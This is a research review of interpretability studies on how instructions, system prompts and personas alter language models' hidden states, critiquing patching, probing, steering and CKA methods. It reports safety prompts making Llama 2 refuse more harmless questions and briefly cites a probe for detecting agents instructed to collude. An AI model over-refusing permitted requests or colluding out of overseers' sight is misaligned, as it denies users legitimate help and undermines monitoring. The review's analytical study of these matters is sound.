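In their patching experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied the last instruction token's states into a run without the instruction. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each in three versions: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences between answers. Some of the tasks came in pairs that shared the same question. For example, given an adjective, the model had to supply its comparative in one task and its opposite in the other.

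In the patched run, a meaningless filler token took the place of the instruction, and the researchers overwrote its state at one or two layers. They scored the result by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. These are some of the average gains for the 1-billion-parameter models:

| Version and task | Best pair of layers | Best single layer |
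|---|---|---|
| Base, whether an animal can fly | 0.17 (layers 4 and 8) | 0.05 at most |
| Base, opposite of an adjective | 0.16 (layers 1 and 14) | 0.14 (layer 1) |
| Fine-tuned, opposite of an adjective | 0.14 (layers 3 and 14) | 0.14 (layer 3) |
| Fine-tuned, colour of an animal | 0.11 (layers 3 and 13) | 0.08 at most |

In the flying task, layers 4 and 8 can each have contributed at most 0.05 alone, so their joint gain of 0.17 is more than the sum of their separate gains. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity:

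```
gain(layers i and j together) ≥ gain(layer i alone) + gain(layer j alone)
```

One possible reason is that the question's tokens attend to the filler position at every layer, and may need the right content there at more than one layer.

The table doesn't show superadditivity everywhere. For opposites in the fine-tuned model, layer 3 alone did as well as the best pair. The definition also counts ties, so any pair that includes the last layer satisfies it automatically. Patching the filler token at that layer changes nothing, because no later layer can pass the change on.

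Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality holds to a significant degree for all models and tasks, but their test can't support this. For each pair of layers, they recorded whether the inequality held in each sample as a 1 or a 0, so the average must lie between 0 and 1. Their published t-values fit a comparison of this average with 50, where they presumably meant 0.5. Every possible result would look significant in that comparison. With 100 samples, an inequality that held exactly half the time would give a t-value of -985, which appears repeatedly in their tables.

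The inequality held in 57 of 100 samples for layers 4 and 8 in the flying task, a count calculated from the t-value. The average gains are still evidence that some layers interact, but superadditivity looks more like a feature of certain tasks than a general property of instructions.

The gains are also modest. Moving the correct answer from far down the list to sixth place would add about 0.17 to the reciprocal rank. On two further tasks, interpreting indirect answers and counting objects, patching didn't improve the reciprocal rank in any of the 1-billion-parameter models. The state at the end of an instruction can carry some of the instruction's effect into a new run, which justifies the term "instruction vector", but it isn't a full substitute for the instruction.

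Linear probes gave a much stronger result. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had a language model reword each of the eight instructions 200 times, then trained a probe to identify the task from the last instruction token. Accuracy was above 98% for every task, in both base and post-trained models. Some of this accuracy may come from words that the rewordings share, as with any probe on prompt text. But if the tasks are as easy to decode from a base model's states as from a chat model's, chat training must help in some other way.

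### Does an instruction select a circuit?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues think chat training turns the instruction vector into a circuit selector. Early layers process all instructions in much the same way, and the vector then determines which attention heads handle the question.

To test this without patching, researchers traced paths through the network. For a given input, each nonlinear step behaves like a fixed linear one, so the whole computation can be written as a sum of paths from input tokens to the answer. There are too many paths to list, so they followed only the tokens that each attention head attended to most. They kept a path if its contribution placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens.

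These paths generally started at the last instruction token more often than at other positions. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction has two sentences, the main request about whether the animal can fly and then a request for a "yes" or "no" answer. Most paths started at the full stop after the first sentence, where the main request was already complete.

The heads on these paths were nearly the same for different tasks in the first two layers, then diverged. Circuit selection predicts this, but it isn't strong evidence for circuit selection, because the tasks also have different answers, which could involve different late heads whether or not the instruction vector selected them. A direct test would be to swap one task's instruction vector for another's and check whether the active heads change to match.

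The late-layer results also depend on the tracing method. When the researchers followed each head's two most attended tokens instead of just the top one, the two methods' sets of active heads overlapped by 0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers, but only by 0.24 to 0.48 in the last two. They ran the path analysis only on the 1-billion-parameter models because of memory limits.

### Ready early, or just in time?

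If the model forms an instruction vector before it reads the question, it prepares for the task early. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, reached a different conclusion for tasks taught by examples. They gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models lists of questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:", that ended with a new question.

Researchers trained linear decoders to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained. The decoders were almost perfect at every formatting token tested, including the "Q", the line breaks and both colons. The researchers then copied each token's state into the same position of a prompt without examples. The state at the final colon, just before the answer, usually restored performance on the task. States at the other tokens restored almost none of it in most tasks, even though the decoders could identify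 the task just as well there.

This is one of the clearest results separating what can be decoded from what the model uses, because both tests ran on the same tokens in the same models. Differences in vocabulary between the tasks explain part of the decoders' success, but accuracy stayed high for tasks that shared a vocabulary.

In two counting tasks, the state at the final colon recovered less than half of the accuracy that examples gave. When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, that state covered only the first. States for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers, but patching the states at the commas alone didn't restore the whole sequence.

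The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Li, Campbell and colleagues required exact answers, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted a small improvement in the correct answer's rank as an effect. A model could store a partial summary at the end of the instruction, then build it into a complete task state just before answering. Li, Campbell and colleagues also acknowledge that they patched one layer at a time, so they would have missed early states that have an effect only in combination across layers. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same written instructions to settle the matter.

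Instructions and examples may not produce the same kind of state. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". For comparison, they replaced the instruction with irrelevant text of similar length or an instruction for another task. When the prompt contained no instruction, adding the vector raised accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50%.

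They then compared the 20 attention heads that mattered most for instructions with the 20 that mattered most for examples. Only 4 heads were on both lists in Llama-3.1-8B, and 7 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. This is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Individual instruction heads also had weaker effects, so reading an instruction seems to involve more of the network.

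Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which could mean that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from making a larger change to the activations. Davidson and colleagues also note that their method didn't find a common representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists.

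### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied prompts in which the system instruction conflicts with the user's, such as when one is to answer in JSON and the other is to answer in plain prose. They wrote 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, tested each pair in both orders by swapping the system and user instructions, and used a program to check which instruction each answer followed.

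All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Developers generally want the system prompt to take precedence, so Llama's behaviour counts as a failure. The researchers asked whether they could still predict from its hidden states at the last prompt token which instruction it would follow.

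| Method | Best layer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features only, no hidden states | n/a | 0.80 |
| Difference of means | 14 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 |
| Difference of means, adjusted for how coordinates vary together | 26 | 0.97 |

The surface features were the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which instruction was in the system prompt. They predict the winner well because some conflicts nearly always end the same way. Adding the plain difference of means improves the prediction by almost nothing, while adding the adjusted version improves it by 17 points.

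The probe's best result, 0.97, came at layer 26 of 32. By then the model may already have settled on its first token, and an opening brace would indicate JSON. The probe could therefore reach 0.97 by detecting the chosen answer, without detecting anything about how the model chose between the two instructions.

The three directions were also very different. The average absolute cosine was 0.02 between the adjusted and plain differences of means, and 0.07 between the plain difference and logistic regression. It was 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees, between the two more accurate directions, the adjusted difference and logistic regression. Random directions in this model would have a cosine of about 0.01, so these two are partly aligned but far from identical.

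Next, the researchers tried to make Llama obey the system prompt by steering at layer 12. They used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". Without steering, 13.2% of the answers followed the system prompt.

The adjusted difference of means was the direction that best separated the outcomes at this layer, but it raised the figure only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Four logistic probes, each trained on one conflict, did little better, with 11% to 26%. But their average reached 39.5% at the same strength and 53.0% at a higher one. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each conflict and leave more of what the conflicts share.

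These percentages cover only coherent answers. Without this restriction, one setting seemed to reach 27.6%, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops, some of which happened to pass the automatic check. Any steering result reported without a check on text quality therefore deserves some suspicion.

The successful vector probably doesn't just represent "obey the system prompt". For lists and greetings, it worked whichever of the two instructions was in the system prompt. For JSON and tense, it worked with one instruction in the system prompt but failed completely when the two were swapped. A vector that only promoted one format or tense would produce this one-sided result. The steering experiments also cover only one model and four of the 41 conflicts.

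### Which direction is "the instruction"?

The Llama results are a good reason not to call a direction the model's representation of a system prompt instruction just because the direction predicts whether the model will follow that instruction. Three methods gave three different directions for the same outcome. The best predictor was nearly useless for steering, and the best steering vector was an average across conflicts, not a direction that any single conflict had produced.

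Even successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour. At most one of them could be the direction through which a prompt normally produces that behaviour, and possibly none is. The wording of the training prompts also matters, as Noël found for directions supposed to detect testing.

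Researchers can describe a direction more accurately by saying how they obtained it and what it did, for example "the average of four probes at layer 12, which raised compliance on four conflicts". To connect a direction to the written instruction, a researcher could remove the direction while leaving the instruction in the prompt. If the model then stops complying but otherwise works normally, the instruction's effect probably depends on that direction. Even then, other directions might matter, and a prompt can also rearrange the states for many inputs in ways that no single vector describes.

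### Instructions that robots encode but don't follow

Robot controllers provide some of the clearest cases of unused instructions. They take camera images and a written command, so researchers can change the command while keeping the scene the same. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four controllers that succeeded on nearly all of their usual tasks. When the command named a different object in a familiar scene, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials.

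Linear probes could accurately recover the newly named object from the controllers' hidden states, so those states contained information from the new command. The controllers did use the command on one set of tasks where the goal varies, since replacing it with a random sentence cut success from at least 97% to 12% or less. They seem to have learned to rely on the scene when it alone predicted the task, and on the command when they needed it.

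Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, argue that such instructions are outweighed rather than unused. They studied controllers that predict future video along with the robot's actions. For two objects, A and B, they compared the hidden states over the image regions that show them:

```
D_A = state over A − state over B, when the command names A
D_B = state over A − state over B, when the command names B
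I = (D_A − D_B) / 2
U = (D_A + D_B) / 2
```

I is the part that depends on the command. U is the part that stays the same when the command changes, including the objects' appearance and any preference the controller learned in training for one of them. In one layer of the OpenWAM controller, the average I had a length of 3.4 and the average U had a length of 26.1.

Adding 32 times I to the states over the named object raised OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%, without retraining. Later layers can therefore respond to the direction in which the controller encodes the command. This differs from the toy model's fourth coordinate, which has no effect at any strength. But an improvement from such a large addition doesn't show that the signal contributed much at its normal strength.

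In a second test, Ji and colleagues shifted the states along U to move the learned preference to the named object, and success reached 50.8%. They take this as further evidence that the command and the preference compete. This evidence is weaker than that from the first test because U also contains the difference in appearance, so the shift might work by making each object look more like the other to the later layers.

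They also trained the controllers with added classifiers to make the named object easier to decode, then discarded the classifiers. OpenWAM's success rate on a wider set of conflicting commands rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. The vector I became about four times as long and kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.90, while U shrank slightly. In this case, better decoding went together with better control, probably because the training strengthened a signal that later layers could already use.

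The signal was already faint. On another set of scenes, linear probes averaged 51.5% accuracy (chance is 50%) across the layers of a controller that ignored commands, and 77.5% in one trained to follow them. "Decodable but not followed" therefore covers both strong signals that don't control the action and weak ones that a habit overrides.

Language-model agents can also state a fact and then act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway. Changing the model's written reasoning strongly affected which action it preferred, so text the model has already generated may influence the action more than some of the information a probe can recover.

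### Tracing a persona through the network

The experiments so far show that a state or direction affects the answer, but they don't show the steps between the instruction and the answer. Researchers use an attribution graph to try to trace those steps for one prompt. They break the hidden states into features, which are directions they can often associate with a concept, and estimate how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

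Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied this method to the system prompt "You are a preschool student. Answer directly." When a user asked for the square root of 27, Claude Haiku 3.5 replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when it had no system prompt or one about a graduate student.

The graph runs from "preschool student" to features for preschool-age children, although the prompt never mentions age, and then to features for role-playing as a child. These increase the activity of features for "I don't know". Anthropic tested part of this chain by steering with the first of the child features. When asked its age, the model normally answers that it is an AI, but with the feature at three times its usual strength, it answered "I'm 5 years old!"

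Besides the persona, a feature for problems that are hard to solve contributed to the refusal. This feature was also active under the graduate-student prompt, where the model answered correctly, so it doesn't cause a refusal by itself. For the square root of 25, the feature was inactive and the model gave the answer under the preschool persona. When Anthropic increased the feature's activity on that question, the model became more likely to refuse under that persona.

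Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, and they come from a single example, but they suggest how an instruction's effect can depend on the question. A researcher who tested the persona features only on easy sums could conclude that those features played no part in refusals to answer.

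## How a prompt rearranges hidden states

Patching and steering test individual states and directions, so they reveal little about how a prompt affects the relations among states. To study those relations, researchers run a model on many inputs with the same prompt and save the hidden state at the same layer and position each time. A thousand stories, each with the question "What topic is this text about?", give a cloud of a thousand points, and the same stories with "What emotion does this text express?" give a second cloud. Changing the prompt may shift all the points in the same way, or it may bring some stories closer together and push others apart.

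### Maps from one cloud to another

Call a story's state x under the first prompt and y under the second. A researcher can look for a single rule, or map, that turns x into y for every story. Some maps can only move the cloud as a whole, while others can change its shape. Imagine the cloud as a pattern of dots on a sheet of rubber:

| Map | Formula | What happens to the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | y = x + b | It slides across the table |
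| Rotation with uniform scaling | y = cQx + b | It also turns or flips over, and grows or shrinks evenly |
| Rotation with scaling by axis | y = DQx + b | It turns, then stretches more in width than in height |
| Affine | y = Mx + b | It can also slant, like a stack of paper pushed sideways at the top |
| Nonlinear | y = g(x) | It can bend, or stretch in one place and not in another |

Here b is a fixed vector, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D stretches each coordinate by its own factor, and M can be any matrix. Each kind of map includes the ones above it as special cases. Steering with a fixed vector is a translation, and the tuned lens applies an affine map.

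Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted all five kinds to the hidden states of three language models and three models that also accept images. One of their six datasets had 1,920 stories, which combined eight emotions with eight topics. They recorded the state at the last prompt token, fitted each map on four fifths of the inputs and tested it on the rest. Their score was the share of the change that a map accounts for:

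```
share explained = 1 − (sum of squared distances from map(x) to y)
                      / (sum of squared distances from x to y)
```

Translation explained the largest share of the change in hidden states for every kind of prompt compared. Moving from scaling by axis to a full affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling by axis and nonlinear maps added little. Translation dominated in early layers, where changing the prompt altered the states only slightly. The other maps contributed more in later layers, where the changes were larger. In early layers, translation explained less of the change in OPT-2.7B, an older base model, than in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models.

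A small part of the change can matter most for the answer. Suppose a prompt about emotion moves every story's state by 10 units in one direction, and also moves happy stories up by 1 unit and sad ones down by 1. With equal numbers of each, translation (the shift all the stories share) accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the squared change. Only the remaining 1% separates happy stories from sad ones.

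### Replacing a prompt with a map

To find out which maps affect behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model under the first prompt, applied a fitted map to the last token's state at one layer, and let the model continue. If the map captures what the second prompt does, the model should answer the second prompt's question without having received it. For comparison, they also patched in the real state from a run with the second prompt.

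Translation alone changed many answers, and each more flexible map brought them closer to the answers for the second prompt. In some printed examples from LLaVA-OneVision, a model that accepts images, the first prompt was "Are there people in this image?" and the second was a question about how many there were. At layer 22 of 28, translation turned "yes" into a number, such as "four". For pictures without people, translation left the answer at "no", but the more flexible maps changed it to "0" or "zero".

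The difference was clearer when the first prompt was "What is the capital of France?" Translating the state by the average shift made the model answer "two" whatever the picture showed. Rotating and uniformly scaling the state gave the same count as the real patched state in five of seven examples. The average shift seems to have carried the request for a number, and perhaps a typical count. The count for the particular picture was apparently already in the state, even though the prompt asked about France, but in an orientation that later layers did not use as an answer. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on seven examples from one model.

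Cheng and Kriegeskorte also measured how well the distances among states matched the task, for instance whether stories with the same emotion lay close together. The affine map was the first to nearly match the second prompt's cloud on this measure. The nonlinear map did best, but only slightly better than the affine map.

The first of these results follows partly from the choice of measure. Translation and rotation with uniform scaling can't change which points are closer together than others, so neither could have improved the score. Among the transformations simpler than the affine map, only scaling each axis separately could have improved the match, and it helped somewhat.

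The small gain from the nonlinear map is also weaker evidence than it seems. The map was a neural network with 512 hidden units, while each state in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096 coordinates. The network's outputs can therefore vary in at most 512 directions, so it can't reproduce every affine map. Cheng and Kriegeskorte rightly treat the share this network explains as a lower bound on what nonlinear maps could explain. Their conclusion that prompts have a roughly affine effect may be correct, but a larger network fitted to more inputs would test it better.

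The clouds matched the task most closely in late layers, where the model's upcoming output could also explain the match. Stories about joy, for example, may lie close together at the last prompt token because the model is about to write "joy" for all of them. This is a real change in geometry, but it needn't mean that the prompt changed how the model represents the stories themselves.

The fitted maps did not depend much on the exact wording of the question. In Llama 3, maps fitted to paraphrases of the emotion question worked about as well on the original question, except in the earliest layers. The maps depended more on the texts, so the instruction does not shift hidden states in the same way for every text. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps to the emotional stories and applied them to passages in various writing styles, translation explained much less of the change in deeper layers.

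All of these experiments used short questions without worked examples, and each intervention changed one token at one layer. A map applied only to the last token can't show what the keys and values at other positions contribute, and that contribution may matter more for a long system prompt.

Translation also mattered far less in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026), which examined clouds of hidden states at tokens that mark relations, in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The paper reports that moving only the centre of a corrupted cloud to its position in a clean run restored almost none of the behaviour, scoring 0.002 and 0.003, while random noise of the same size scored 0.024 and 0.023. Restoring the cloud's shape without moving its centre worked nearly as well as restoring both. How much translation matters may therefore depend on which states make up the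 cloud.

### A score that ignores shifts

Instead of fitting maps, many researchers summarize the similarity of two clouds in one number. A common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which became popular for comparing neural networks after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The states under one prompt form the rows of a matrix X, and the states under the other form the rows of Y, in the same order. After subtracting each matrix's average row from all its rows, the researcher computes:

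```
CKA(X, Y) = ||YᵀX||² / ( ||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY|| )
```

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 when the clouds have the same shape and lower when their shapes differ. Subtracting the average removes any translation, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. Rotating a cloud or scaling it uniformly also leaves CKA unchanged. CKA therefore can't detect either of the first two kinds of map in the table.

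Three points are enough to show why this matters. Suppose a toy model has two numbers in each hidden state and refuses a request whenever the second number is above 3.5. Without a system prompt, three requests have the states (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), so the model answers all of them. Now compare two possible effects of a system prompt:

| Effect of the prompt | New states | CKA with the old states | Requests refused |
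|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 4 to the second number | (0, 4), (3, 4), (0, 7) | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Triples the first number | (0, 0), (9, 0), (0, 3) | 0.85 | 0 of 3 |

The old states average (1, 1), and subtracting that average leaves (-1, -1), (2, -1) and (-1, 2). The shifted states average (1, 5), and subtracting that leaves the same three points, so CKA is 1 even though the prompt reversed every answer. The stretch lowers CKA to 0.85 without changing any answer.

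### How system prompts scored

Usama and Chang used CKA to compare each of their 20 system prompts with no system prompt. At every layer, they averaged the score over 100 queries and counted the layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. These are the shares of changed layers, averaged over the 14 smaller models:

| Category | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
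| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

Length doesn't explain the gap, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts. The gap also appeared in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 81.5% for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts.

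Usama and Chang justify the 0.95 threshold by comparing states under identical prompts, where CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They place 0.95 about 300 standard deviations below that average, but the correct figure is about 16, since (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 = 15.7. This is still far outside the noise, and thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99 ranked the models in almost the same order. The difference between persona and safety prompts therefore looks real, but the interpretation that models "see" safety prompts without deeply acting on them is doubtful.

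### Do models act on safety prompts?

Usama and Chang computed CKA separately for each query, with the query's tokens as the points. A prompt can therefore move different queries in different directions without lowering the score, as long as all the tokens within a query shift by the same amount in the same direction. For example, a safety prompt could shift every token of a harmful request equally towards refusal and leave harmless requests unchanged, and CKA would be 1 for both.

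A low score is even less surprising given the 100 queries used, which covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and ordinary instructions. A Shakespearean persona applies to all of these, but an instruction to refuse requests about violence or hacking rarely applies to any. We would expect it to change little here even if it worked perfectly on harmful requests.

Earlier experiments found that safety prompts shift hidden states. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested three safety prompts on eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their 200 questions all began with "How to". Half were harmful, and the harmless half had similar lengths and used the same verbs. Without a safety prompt, the final-layer states at the last prompt token separated the two kinds of question. Adding a safety prompt moved both kinds in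 similar directions, usually towards states in which the model refused more often, but did not noticeably improve the separation.

Adding a safety prompt reduced Orca-2's compliance with the harmful questions from 54% to 2% or 3%. It also raised Llama 2's refusal rate on the harmless questions from 4% to between 10% and 21%.

Zheng and colleagues judged the directions from two-dimensional plots of the last layer, where the state already reflects the coming answer. The states for harmful and harmless questions also didn't move by exactly the same vector, so safety prompts may do more than shift all the states together. But these results show that a prompt can change many answers while moving the states in a way that CKA would largely fail to detect.

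CKA also tends to be too high when there are few points with many coordinates. With two distinct points in each cloud, it is always exactly 1. A short query may have only about 20 tokens, and two unrelated clouds of 20 random points with 4,096 independent coordinates would score about 0.995. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about correcting such biases. The bias is smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly along a few directions. Persona prompts did push the score below 0.95, but the bias still makes subtle changes harder to detect.

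Usama and Chang checked CKA against two other measures. CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of states after rotating one to fit the other and normally subtracts each set's average first. Its correlation with the cosine similarity between the states was only 0.03. They dismiss the cosine as a negative control because it doesn't capture relations among states. But if they computed it without subtracting the averages, it was the only measure that could have detected a uniform shift.

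### What the probe and the layer profiles add

The claim that models "see" safety prompts rests on classifiers that identified a prompt's category with 97.8% accuracy. Usama and Chang trained them on 1,900 examples, which paired each of 100 queries with each of 19 prompts, using five-fold cross-validation. They don't mention keeping all of a prompt's examples in the same fold. If they split the examples at random, every prompt in the test data also appeared in the training data with other queries. A classifier could then learn to recognize the 19 individual prompts and memorize each one's category.

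With only 19 prompts, the classifier would usually be able to separate even random groups, so it has to be tested on prompts it wasn't trained on.

The split matters more in some studies than in others. In *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, a LessWrong post, the AUROC of a probe for identifying agents instructed to collude fell from 0.60–0.66 to 0.55–0.60 when the test held out whole scenarios. Without such a test, the 97.8% shows that different prompts leave different traces, which is nearly guaranteed, but not that the models represent safety instructions as a category.

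Usama and Chang also compared three restrictive safety prompts with a permissive one, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." They count the permissive prompt among their four safety prompts, so it contributes to the 7.3%. In each model, they calculated the average CKA at every layer for the restrictive prompts and for the permissive one, then correlated the two sets of values. The correlation averaged 0.997. They conclude that the two kinds of prompt use nearly identical computational pathways.

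But these lists record only how much the states changed at each layer, not in which direction. A theorem in the same paper helps to show this. If a prompt changes the centred states by a small amount E, the first-order terms in CKA cancel, so the score depends on E only through its square. Changes of E and −E therefore lower CKA by almost exactly the same amount, and two prompts that pushed a model in opposite directions would have matching profiles.

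Comparing the states under the two prompts directly would be more informative. The correlation also needs a baseline, such as the correlation between safety and format prompts. If CKA falls in the same late layers for almost any prompt, a high correlation is weak evidence about safety.

Usama and Chang tested whether the changed layers affect behaviour, but only on ten programming questions. They replaced the states in the five most changed layers with states from a run without the system prompt, then did the same with the five least changed layers. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the states in the most changed layers had a larger effect on how much of the output looked like code.

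This is not evidence about refusals, and depth may explain part of the difference. In several model families, the sharpest drop in CKA came in the last 6% of the layers. A replacement that late leaves the model far fewer layers in which to read the system prompt again than an early one does.

Their remaining evidence is a correlation of 0.76 between the share of a model's layers that changed and how much its answers differed across system prompts. The correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that safety prompts have less effect than persona prompts within a model. The measurements support the narrower claim that safety prompts barely change the relations among the tokens of ordinary queries. To find out whether models act on safety prompts, researchers would need to test the prompts with harmful requests.

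### A map of personas

A persona prompt can also shift the average state, and the shifts for different personas are related. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied 275 roles, from "editor" to "leviathan", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They kept the answers in which the model took on the role and averaged the middle layer's states over all the answer tokens, so each point in this cloud represents a whole persona instead of a single input.

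Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the personas varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as "bard" and "ghost" lay towards one end, and roles such as "consultant" and "reviewer" towards the other.

The models' default assistant persona was almost at the second end of this direction. On a scale from 0 for the lowest role to 1 for the highest, it was 0.03 from the nearer end. Along the next nine directions it was much closer to the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

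Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average state for the default assistant minus the average for the roles that a model played fully. Steering along this axis changed how readily the models took on other identities.

Models also moved along the axis in long conversations without any system prompt. They stayed near the assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the change since the model's previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

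The low number of dimensions applies to hidden states averaged over many answers. Individual hidden states differ much more, because averaging removes most of the variation between questions. In a set of ordinary chats, the persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations.

The averages also mix the effect of the prompt with that of the text the model wrote. A model playing a bard may write verse, and verse could produce different hidden states from business prose whatever the instruction was. Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's base model on the chat model's answers and found nearly identical main directions. They take this as a sign that the directions come from pretraining, but we would also expect it if the directions partly reflect the style of the answers. To isolate the system prompt's effect, a researcher could compare the states at the last prompt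 token, before the model has written anything.

### The same task through different geometry

Different ways of prompting a model for the same task can arrange its hidden states differently. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had base models sort sentences into categories such as joy, sadness and fear. They prompted the models with a written instruction, labelled examples, or a soft prompt, a short series of vectors trained to improve performance on the task. The model's weights stay fixed in all three cases.

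They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the categories, using a score called manifold capacity. Roughly, this is the number of categories that a linear classifier can separate per dimension. They applied it to the average state over the sentence's own tokens and to the state at the last prompt token:

| Prompt | Over the sentence | At the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Little change | Easier to separate, from about layer 8 |
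| Labelled examples | Easier to separate in early and middle layers | Easier to separate than with an instruction |
| Soft prompt | Little change in early layers | Between the other two, with the effect mostly in late layers |

Kirsanov and colleagues call the three methods' performance comparable, which is only loosely true. The instruction did better than five or fewer examples but worse than larger sets, and soft prompts consistently did better than examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the sentences for the main experiments, but the researchers repeated the key single-task tests on two public datasets.

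Better separation did not always lead to better answers. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples the prompt contained. Category separation in the final layer hardly varied, and even in the worst runs it was better than with the instruction. The models had separated the categories, but their unembedding matrices did not map them to the right words.

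The labels in the examples had little effect on the hidden states over the sentence. Replacing the category names with letters, or consistently swapping them so that "Joy" became "Anger", left the arrangement much the same. Examples of a different task, such as sorting sentences by topic, also made the emotion categories easier to separate in the middle layers, though less than emotion examples did. Much of the rearrangement therefore seems to come from having similar sentences in the prompt, whatever the task.

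Late in the network, examples of a different task had the opposite effect. More examples of the topic task made the emotion categories harder to separate at the last prompt token. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that the model discards features that are no longer needed as it computes an answer about topic.

Their results for instructions fit the work of Cheng and Kriegeskorte, who measured only the last prompt token. A short classification instruction seems to affect mostly that token and to leave the hidden states of the sentence being classified almost unchanged. This can't be true of all instructions, since Usama and Chang found that persona and format prompts change the relations among a query's tokens in many layers. An instruction to write like a Shakespearean actor may affect how a model processes every word of a question, while an instruction to name an emotion may matter mainly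 just before the model answers.

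## What "prompt-induced topology" could mean

Shifting, stretching and regrouping hidden states are all changes of geometry. People who say that a prompt creates a topology usually mean something more dramatic. The opening post of *LLM "curving" via prompting* contrasts ordinary token-by-token prediction with "self-organization", in which a gravity well supposedly generates coherence by itself. Its prompt is an instruction to create two wells and produce a short poem in each. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, more cautiously suggests that a model's output space may have regions that responses settle into and that resist disturbance up to a point.

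*The topology of LLM behavior*, also on LessWrong, describes a conversation as a point moving through a landscape that the model recomputes at every token. Text already in the conversation can strengthen, weaken or remove the landscape's attractors. The author calls this a mental image, not a formalism, and says someone would still have to define a "state" and a "step".

This is a reasonable image, since next-token probabilities change with every token and one sentence in a system prompt can affect a whole conversation. But it could stand for at least four different claims.

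### Four readings

| Reading | Exact statement | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | For the same inputs, layer and position, the cloud of hidden states has a different number of pieces or holes than under a matched control prompt | The difference recurs on new inputs and exceeds the variation between samples | The counts agree within that variation |
| Attractor | Under the prompt, generation moves towards a region and returns to it after a disturbance | Disturbed runs rejoin undisturbed ones, more reliably than under control prompts | They stay apart, or rejoin just as well under the controls |
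| Pathway | Different attention heads or MLP features produce the answer | Disabling a component changes the answer under one prompt but not the other | The same components matter equally under both |
| Weights | The stored parameters change | A parameter differs after the prompt | All parameters are identical before and after |

Only the shape reading is directly about topology in the mathematical sense, and testing it requires a way to count pieces and holes in a finite set of points. The attractor reading is about dynamics, or how something changes over time, but it is linked to topology because mathematicians count the appearance of a new attractor as a topological change in a system's behaviour. The pathway reading uses "topology" as engineers do for a wiring diagram, although a prompt leaves the wiring unchanged and affects only which connections matter. Circuit tracing gives this reading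 some tentative support. The weight reading is false for ordinary chat.

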